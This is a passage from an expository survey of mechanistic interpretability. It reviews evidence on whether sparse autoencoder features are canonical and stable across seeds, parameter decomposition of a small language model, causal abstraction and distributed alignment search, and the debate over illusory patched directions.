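Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). They tested whether SAEs find such a set, using eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features each.

To test completeness, they inserted single features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered this information, and the added feature duplicated it. Features tended to improve the reconstruction if their cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close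 match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". The reconstruction error fell with every doubling in size, from 2.72 to 1.14, so even the largest dictionary may have been incomplete.

Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because their features may combine things the network represents separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six features can describe any coloured shape, but it uses two features for each one. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one per object, so the sparsity penalty favours it even though the network has no separate unit for "blue square".

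Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, with only 2,304 features, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large dictionary. The large dictionary's feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the results are good evidence that many features are partly combinations and weaker evidence that they are entirely combinations.

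Dictionary size also affects how stable a feature's role appears. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Narrower features have fewer contexts in which their roles could change. If a dictionary had a separate feature for every input, every feature would have a stable role, but the dictionary would fail the held-out-context test because none of its features would apply to a new input.

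### The same network with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Both SAEs had a dictionary size of 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

The numbering of features is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm that pairs features one-to-one across the two dictionaries and maximises the average similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features met this standard. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, the figure was 30%.

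Adding more seeds reduced the share of features without a counterpart only slowly. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test. A clear description is therefore poor evidence that another training run would produce the same feature.

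Circuits can differ between separately trained networks because the networks themselves differ. Here the two SAEs are different descriptions of the same activations in one network, so their disagreement isn't multiple realisation.

The result also depends on the kind of SAE. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its SAEs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies that found high overlap used smaller dictionaries and ReLU instead of TopK. In their tests, overlap was higher with ReLU and longer training, and lower with larger dictionaries.

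### Stable regions with unstable axes

If a feature does not reappear in a new dictionary, that dictionary may lack the information, or it may represent the same information with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to distinguish these cases. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. For each feature, they computed the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. This share averaged about 75%. They called a feature stable if its share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%.

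The unstable features mattered less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, and this still did much less damage. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

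As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. They created 100 true features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different SAEs can describe the same plane using different directions, just as two people can describe positions on the same map using either north and east or north-east and north-west.

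The region in GPT-2 is much less compact than a plane, since its effective number of dimensions is about 60% of the total. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that the artificial example doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

Better training is another possible remedy. Training for longer reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made a larger difference:

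| Type of SAE | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active features, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. In this comparison, the more accurate dictionaries were less stable. Gerasimov and colleagues largely avoided this trade-off by matching features across dictionaries. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was about as accurate as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features, but building it required training several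 SAEs.

Stability also seems to reflect something the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although automatic descriptions of them could still score well.

### Does a feature have the same effect in every context?

A feature that reappears in every dictionary could still do different things in different contexts. Most labels are based on what activates a feature, which is only half of its functional role. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to describe separately what activates a feature and which words become more likely when an experimenter strengthens it. They obtained well-supported descriptions of both for 215 features in Gemma-2-2B.

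The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29% of the features. For another 64%, the concepts were different but related. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu, and another responds to the word "alone" and promotes words such as "horrible". For the remaining 7%, the concepts had no clear connection, as with a feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". A language model helped to sort the pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A feature with different inputs and outputs can still have one stable role, but a label such as "tourism feature" would describe only part of it.

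Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested more directly whether one feature has the same effect in different contexts. They removed single features from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts each and recorded the change in the logits:

Δ = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

They used the SAE's reconstruction in both cases so that its errors would not be mistaken for an effect of the feature. A feature has only one decoder direction, so removing it always changes the layer's activations along the same line. If Δ points in different directions in different contexts, the difference must come from later computation.

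They measured agreement by the average cosine similarity between the logit changes in each pair of contexts. Suppose removing a feature changes the logits for "France", "Japan" and "Spanish" by (−2, 1, 0) in one context and (−2, 0, 1) in another. The similarity is 4/5 = 0.8, so the effects are fairly consistent. If removing a feature lowers only the logit for "apple" in one context and only the logit for "car" in another, the similarity is zero.

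Hoang and colleagues expected consistent effects from "value-like" features, which are tied to fixed information such as the country a city is in. "Pointer-like" features help with an operation, such as copying, whose result depends on the prompt. The researchers looked for these among features active on at least 90% of a task's examples.

| | Value-like | Pointer-like |
|---|---|---|
| Features with enough data | 10,632 | 239 |
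| Effects in a single direction | 25 | 3 |
| Effects within a few directions | 2,032 | 3 |

Only about 0.2% of the value-like features had an effect in a single direction, although about 19% had effects that varied within a small number of directions. Most of the others either had effects scattered over many directions or fitted none of the patterns in the analysis. The counts combine three types of SAE and include a pointer-like feature more than once if the researchers selected it for several tasks.

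The pointer-like features still mattered to the tasks. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to sets of random words. Removing nine pointer-like features together from a TopK SAE reduced accuracy on this task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other similarly active features reduced it to 93.6% on average.

This is strong evidence against assuming that strengthening a feature will always push the output in the same direction, but weaker evidence that features have unstable roles. A name-mover head would also have scattered effects by this measure, because it raises "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another, even though it copies the name it attends to in both cases. The measure also counts every word in the vocabulary, so a feature might reliably support "France" while its many small effects on other words varied. Hoang and colleagues compared different kinds of SAE, not SAE features with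 neurons or heads, so we can't tell from their study whether features are more or less stable than the units they were meant to replace.

### Splitting the weights

SAEs describe a network's activations, but the weights carry out the computation. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to split the weights into parts that each perform a small part of that computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a new version of this method to a language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

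Their method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder Δ:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Given an input x, subcomponent c computes the number V_cᵀx, multiplies the vector U_c by it, and adds the result to the output. V_c determines what the subcomponent responds to, and U_c determines what it adds. Unlike an attention head, a subcomponent can span all the heads in a layer.

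A second network learns to estimate how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimated importance is g, multiplying the subcomponent by any number between g and 1 should leave the model's output unchanged. A subcomponent with g = 1 therefore has to stay intact, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount or be removed. Training also favours decompositions in which few subcomponents are important at once.

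The key requirement is that ablating any combination of the unimportant subcomponents leaves the output unchanged. Suppose subcomponent A raises a logit by 3 and subcomponent B lowers it by 3. Removing both has no effect, so a test that only removed all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once could wrongly classify both as unimportant. Removing only A lowers the logit by 3 and removing only B raises it by 3, so testing every combination would show that both are important.

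This requirement addresses only one kind of context dependence, which is how a part's role depends on the state of the rest of the network. An ordinary ablation shows whether a part matters while everything else is in one particular state. Under this requirement, a part counts as unnecessary on an input only if it stays unnecessary whichever of the other unnecessary parts are present. The part may still have different roles on different inputs.

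The test also discourages the splitting that affects SAEs. If the method divided one mechanism into many narrow copies, each for a different input, the right copy would work alone, but the test would also switch on some of the others, and their combined output would be too large and in the wrong direction. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the model always used about 6,500 to 7,000. For transcoders, a relative of SAEs that imitates the computation of feed-forward layers, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

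### What the decomposition found

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Its decomposition contained 9,972 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 were important at any one token. The others could be kept or removed in about 2^9767 combinations, too many to test, so Bushnaq and colleagues sampled combinations at random and also searched adversarially for the ones that would do the most damage.

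The decomposition did fairly well on random combinations, which raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. It did much worse when a search looked for damaging combinations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. For comparison, setting all the weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. The decomposition clearly doesn't fully meet the requirement, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may not be desirable.

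Their results support the suspicion that heads are the wrong unit. In the attention layer they studied most closely, every subcomponent that helps determine where the heads attend spanned more than one head. Even previous-token attention, which researchers usually attribute to one head, was spread across several.

An explanation found without the adversarial test can fail when that test is applied. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first searched without the adversarial test and found only six subcomponents responsible for this prediction. Some carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and the others respond to "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six active, the probability rose to 0.895. But when an adversarial search chose which of the other subcomponents to switch back on, and how strongly,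 the probability fell below 0.0005.

With the adversarial test included, the search kept 150 subcomponents, and the most damaging combination still reduced the probability to 0.443. The six are enough to produce "her" when everything else is off, but they do not suppress pathways that would favour other words. Circuits found by removing everything outside them at once, as in the John-and-Mary task, could have the same weakness.

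For "The prince lost", the model favours "his". The explanation for this prompt has 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the first prompt in the same positions. When restricted to the six most important subcomponents from the "prince" prompt, the model predicted "his" even for the princess. This suggests that "his" is the default and that information about a female character overrides it.

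Some subcomponents still have more than one role. One in the "princess" explanation is active on female names but also in other contexts, including scientific ones. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some subcomponents take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether V_cᵀx is strongly positive or strongly negative. Such a subcomponent adds U_c in one context and subtracts it in the other. We can check the sign on any new input to see which role applies.

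### Does a network have natural joints?

Lee Sharkey led *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which sets out the goal of dividing networks into their natural parts. Sharkey also worked on Leask and colleagues' study, which found no canonical features, and on the Goodfire decomposition. A realist can treat the study's result as a reason to look for a better method, and the decomposition as progress. If the weights contain real mechanisms, a good method should find about the same number of them however many parts it is allowed to use. The Goodfire method did, but this does not show that it found the same mechanisms each time.

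Bushnaq and colleagues call parts that meet all their criteria strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but only if one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. They also had to choose a definition of a simple part, and are not confident that they chose the best one.

Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts, and point out that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is one step in an account of a brain circuit, but it also has its own explanation in terms of ion channels opening and closing. Neither account is more mechanistic than the other. Similarly, researchers who want to control a model's output may need to divide the model differently from those who want to detect deception. Williams and colleagues call this position explanatory pluralism.

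A realist could reply that ablation in any combination is a neutral test, since the network determines whether a decomposition passes. A pluralist could answer that the test already assumes a purpose, which is to predict the effects of changing the weights. Both points seem right, because we choose the purpose, but whether a decomposition serves it depends on the network. The six subcomponents are a reasonable answer to how information about the princess's gender reaches the pronoun, but a bad guide to whether the model will still predict "her" after someone deletes other parts of it.

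The evidence from SAEs also suggests that a network can have some natural parts without dividing completely into them. In Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, the plane was a real part of the structure and every dictionary could recover it, but the choice of axes within it was largely arbitrary. In GPT-2, about half of the features reappeared in nearly every TopK dictionary, so researchers have better grounds for treating those features as parts of the network than for treating every feature in a single dictionary that way.

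## When does a network implement a higher-level algorithm?

Researchers often claim that a network runs a particular algorithm. For example, they might say that GPT-2 small completes the John-and-Mary sentence by finding the repeated name and giving the other one. Such a claim describes how the network's parts work together on a task, which a list of the parts doesn't do, even if they are stable. According to causal abstraction, the claim is true if a detailed causal model of the network can be mapped to a simpler model of the algorithm so that matching interventions have matching effects.

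### Two models and two maps

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. Running the model means applying the rules in order. An intervention overrides a variable's rule, usually by fixing the variable's value, which can change the values of later variables.

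The definition of abstraction needs two such models. The low-level model L is the network, and its variables are the inputs, neurons and outputs. The high-level model H is the algorithm. It also needs two maps. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

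τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i)

Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result (left) must end in the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm (right). The interventions on internal variables make this condition demanding, because two systems with the same outputs could easily meet it if we intervened only on the inputs.

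In the simplest case, called constructive abstraction, each variable in the algorithm has its own group of neurons. The groups don't overlap, and the map can ignore neurons outside them.

### A network that compares two pairs

Psychologists have tested children and chimpanzees on a task with two pairs of objects. The question is whether both pairs show the same relation, either because both match or because both don't. If we write the objects as zeros and ones, A₁ to A₄, a circuit of three equality gates solves the task:

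B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small ReLU network that implements this circuit. The first layer has two neurons for each pair:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

At least one neuron in each pair is always zero, so h₁ + h₂ is the size of the first difference, a = |x₁ − x₂|, and h₃ + h₄ is the size of the second, b = |x₃ − x₄|. The four neurons of the second layer compute ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output adds these up with weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

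y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

To translate the network's state into the circuit's, we copy the inputs, set B₁ to 1 if h₁ = h₂ and to 0 otherwise, and do the same for B₂ with h₃ and h₄. We set C to 1 if y is zero and to 0 if y is positive. The second layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

The minus signs in the last weights are essential, as the table shows.

| First pair, second pair | a, b | y with −0.99 | y with +0.99 | Correct C |
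|---|---|---|---|---|
| same, same | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| different, same | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 0 |
| same, different | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 0 |
| different, different | 1, 1 | 0 | 1.98 | 1 |

With positive weights, y would be zero only when both pairs match, so the network would give the wrong answer when both pairs differ.

An interchange intervention tests the inside of the network. On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, only the first pair matches, so C = 0. Suppose we replace h₁ and h₂ with their values on the input 1, 0, 0, 0, which are 1 and 0. Then a and b are both 1, y is zero, and the translated state has B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0 and C = 1. If we instead set B₁ to 0 in the circuit, keeping the input 1, 1, 1, 0, we also get B₂ = 0 and C = 1. The two results agree for every other swap of this kind too, because a and b can only be 0 or 1, and the table covers all four combinations.

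We can also give the network other numbers and use the circuit to test whether they are equal. Some algebra shows that y is positive exactly when the larger of a and b is more than 199 times the smaller. The network is therefore wrong only when neither pair matches and one difference is more than 199 times the other. This never happens with whole numbers from 0 to 199. If we allow 200, the network fails on, for example, 0, 200, 0, 1, where the differences are 200 and 1. It fails on only 1,600 of the roughly 1.6 billion possible inputs, about one in a million, so a random test would almost certainly miss these failures.

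We could say that the network implements the equality circuit with rare mistakes, or that it perfectly implements a messier algorithm whose last step checks for a ratio above 199. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the less accurate description can be the better explanation. If we always chose the algorithm that fitted perfectly, we could never say that the network had made a mistake.

The match also depends on which interventions we allow. Suppose we force h₁ and h₂ both to 1, which no input can do. They are equal, so the rule would set B₁ to "same", but their sum is 2 and the rest of the network treats the pair as different. The map therefore has to be defined only for combinations of values that some input produces.

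### Many networks, one algorithm

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proves that any map of this constructive kind combines three operations. It drops some variables, groups others, and merges some of their values. In the example, it drops the second layer, groups h₁ with h₂, and treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value, "different". Each operation discards detail, so we can't recover the network from the algorithm.

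Many networks therefore share this circuit. If the inputs are zeros and ones, we could replace −0.99 with any number greater than −1 and at most 0. We could also replace the hidden layer, which comes from the comparing network described earlier, with that of the counting network. Then h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the second layer computes a as h₁ − 2h₂. The hidden values (0, 0) and (2, 1) now both mean "same", and (1, 0) means "different". Every interchange intervention still agrees with the circuit, even though the new network detects a mismatch by a different method.

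This gives a precise sense in which different mechanisms can realise the same function, but it doesn't settle how finely to describe them. A more detailed algorithm with a variable for "number of ones in the first pair" would fit the counting version but not the original, because (0, 0) in the original could mean either no ones or two. We can use causal abstraction to test whether a network implements a given algorithm, but we still have to choose the algorithm.

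One network can implement several algorithms. Our network also implements a circuit that computes B₁ and does everything else in a single step. These two descriptions are compatible, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) found that incompatible descriptions can fit the same network too.

### Finding the map in a trained network

We knew which neurons to group because someone had designed the network. After training, variables usually share neurons, as features do in superposition. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small model that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two neurons store the inputs on axes turned by 20°:

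y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂, y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The input (1, 0) gives neuron values of (0.94, −0.34), and (0, 1) gives (0.34, 0.94). Suppose we want to change only the second input from 0 to 1 in the first run. If we copy y₂ from the second run into the first, we get (0.94, 0.94), which no input produces, and the output stays at 0. If we first turn the axes back, the two states are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the second coordinate then gives (1, 1), and turning the axes again gives (1.28, 0.60), for which the model correctly outputs 1.

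In a trained network, nobody knows the angle in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and other colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and how many coordinates the variable may occupy.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate the activations of the chosen layer in both runs.
3. Replace the variable's coordinates in the base run with those from the source run, rotate back, and let the network finish.
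4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and record its output.
5. Adjust the rotation, but not the network, to make the algorithm's output more probable in the network. Repeat with many pairs of inputs.

The rotation is the alignment map. It says which internal values of the network count as which values of a variable. Researchers then test it on new pairs by interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

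IIA = interventions with matching outputs / all interventions tested

If the base and source inputs are always the same, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to the network's ordinary accuracy. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the two-pairs task and could not align the equality circuit with groups of neurons, but found it by rotating one hidden layer. Geiger, Harding and Icard include this step in their definition, on which a network implements an algorithm if we can first re-describe the network's variables, for instance by rotating them, and then find a constructive abstraction. They leave open which re-descriptions to allow, though the value of their account depends on that choice.

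### Does everything implement everything?

Philosophers raised this problem long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. Putnam's functionalism identified mental states by their place in a table of transitions. In 1988 he argued that if a simple mapping is enough for implementation, a physical system can implement such a table far too easily. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

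Suppose a program goes through the states P, Q, P, and a rock warming in the sun passes through three slightly different physical states, r₁, r₂ and r₃. If we count r₁ and r₃ as P and r₂ as Q, the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order. With enough labels, almost any object could run almost any program.

David Chalmers replied that an implementation must have a separate part for each part of the computation, and that these parts must affect one another as the computation requires, even in situations that never arise. Nothing about the rock ensures that it would have entered a different state if the program had received a different input. Causal abstraction imposes the same requirement through its interventions, so one might expect it to avoid the triviality problem.

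Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it doesn't escape if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
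3. From every layer, each possible output is reachable by some choice of activations.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy assumption 2 if we ignore rounding. They also cite evidence that assumption 3 mostly holds in practice, though it can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies.

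The proof builds the map one layer at a time. In ordinary runs, a layer has at most one activation per input, and there are only countably many inputs. The real numbers are uncountable, so the map can label every activation with several numbers, each of which identifies the activation on its own. Each number then contains everything about the input, and a lookup table can convert it to the value of whichever variable we assign to it.

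An interchange intervention combines coordinates from different runs, such as 17.3 from the source and 4.2 from the base. No ordinary run produces this combination, so we can define the map to send it back to any unused activation. We choose one that makes the rest of the network produce the output the algorithm requires for this combination. The strict form of Assumption 3 used in the proof guarantees uncountably many suitable activations, and only countably many combinations need one, so we never run out. Repeating this for each layer makes the network agree with the algorithm under every interchange intervention, including combinations of several.

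The map in this proof already contains the answers. It satisfies Chalmers's requirements for parts and for effects under intervention, but its parts are defined using the algorithm.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The proof doesn't establish whether such a map can be learned from data. Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. On the two-pairs task, rotations gave the same pattern that Geiger and colleagues had found, in which the equality variables were much harder to locate in the third layer of a small network than in earlier ones. With the more powerful map, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. The most complex maps still achieved IIA above 80% on networks with random weights.

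The next experiment used the John-and-Mary task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The two smallest models never learn this task, and the 410-million-parameter model begins to learn it only after about 3,000 training steps. Yet the non-linear map reached 100% IIA on models of every size with random weights.

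The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they violate assumption 5. Their activations still distinguish the inputs, and each name is still the output for some activations, so a powerful enough map can apparently do the task itself. We can't tell from IIA alone whether the algorithm is in the network or the map.

None of the maps worked on the two-pairs task for an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable before comparing anything, and IIA stayed at about 50%. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but further tests suggested that the reversible network was too small to learn it.

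Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if we allow any map, finding one that works is not evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

### Which maps should count?

The obvious remedy is to use only linear maps, as most work with DAS does. Besides being convenient, this fits how attention heads and neurons work: they begin by multiplying their input by fixed weights, so they can easily use information that lies along a direction. In Pythia-410M, IIA with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's performance during training and approached 100% only at the end, as we would expect if IIA detected something the model had learned.

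Some networks store variables non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that mark a symbol's position by the size of a vector instead of its direction. They knew of no pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Linear maps can also overfit. A rotation of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream has 294,528 adjustable parameters, and Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map sometimes gave an interchange intervention accuracy higher than the model's own accuracy. They were inclined to favour linear maps on the Pythia evidence, but said they could not turn this intuition into an argument.

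Another approach is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network. In Pythia-410M, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. The complexity required fell as the model learned, which is more informative than any single score. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity is too much, but we can compare each result with that of the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. If both reach 100%, the score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

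A third reply is that the map should generalise. This requirement resembles the held-out-context test for descriptions of components. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, IIA was low. The map generalised to new sentences only when they used names from the training set.

Geiger, Harding and Icard rely mainly on this third reply. They accept the theorem and even accept that, in a minimal sense, the network implements all those algorithms, since the map really would let us control the network as if it ran any of them. They deny that all such claims are explanatory. To illustrate, they describe a circuit with the same inputs and output as the equality circuit but different insides:

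D₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

D₂ = the correct final answer, computed directly from all four inputs

C = D₂

D₁ has no effect on the output. But if we define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 whenever D₁ = D₂, the circuit becomes an exact translation of the original one. Setting B₁ to 1 then means fixing D₁ at 1 and rewriting D₂ so that it only checks whether A₃ = A₄. This gives perfect control, but few people would say that the circuit solves the task by comparing the results of two comparisons.

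The difference matters when we want to predict how a system will handle new inputs. If a child really compares the two relations, they should still succeed when we replace the second pair of objects with a pair of arrows, provided they can tell up from down. We have no such reason to expect success from a system that computes the answer in one step. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which causal variables located with linear maps helped to predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. This supports using generalisation as a test, but it doesn't establish how different the new inputs need to be.

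### Dormant pathways

Even a map that is linear, simple and general can be controversial. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that DAS can find a direction that controls the output although the network doesn't normally use it. Their smallest example has one input x, three hidden neurons and one output:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

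The signal passes through h₃. The neuron h₁ carries the input but is disconnected from the output, and h₂ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero on every input. If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value of h₃ from a run on x = 5, the output changes to 5. Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ instead gives the hidden values (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because h₁ differs between the two runs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to h₂, which affects the output.

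Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find directions that carry the order of the names at two places between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. One was a feed-forward layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and the other was the residual stream. The patches came from prompts with the names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should make the model favour the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100% in the logit difference means that the model favoured the wrong name on average.

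| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lies in these dimensions, most of its effect disappeared. They concluded that the patch had activated a dormant pathway. They regard the direction in the residual stream as a genuine success, partly because other experiments on the circuit support it.

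Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for illusions also classifies good directions as illusory. In the three-neuron network, they remove the disconnected part of the h₃ direction (0, 0, 1), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along this remaining direction raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

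That figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length one, and if we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the patch gives 5 and the whole effect survives. (Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss completely.) The test still can't identify the illusion in the example meant to explain it. With rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction also keeps its whole effect, and without rescaling it keeps 40%, more than the good direction does.

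Wu and colleagues also point out that inputs naturally cause variation along dimensions that later weights ignore, so they see a direction that includes some of this variation as an ordinary fact about the network's geometry. They argue that DAS found nothing misleading in the feed-forward layer, because the IIA there was at most 4.2%, while the model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure, the shift in the logit difference, by arguing that several components usually perform a task together, so one that shifts the difference by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

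*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) takes a more general approach to the dispute by comparing the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the entire state at the same place, which involves no learning. If a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In GPT-2 small's feed-forward layer, patching the learned direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%, so the rest of the layer must have increased it by roughly 55 percentage points.

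Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS tends to select directions with a larger effect than replacing the whole input, because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, intervening on a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. When they changed the objective to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. IIA can fail to reveal this excess because it counts only whether the answer changes, not by how much.

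An excess doesn't prove that a direction is meaningless. Patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also has a larger effect than patching the whole stream (140.7% versus 123.6%). In the three-neuron network there is no excess, since patching the illusory direction and patching the whole layer both change the output from 1 to 5. The illusory direction is also linear, uses a single dimension and works for every pair of inputs, so it meets the requirements of all three replies to the triviality problem. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between illusory and genuine directions is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer would make the illusory direction the genuine one.

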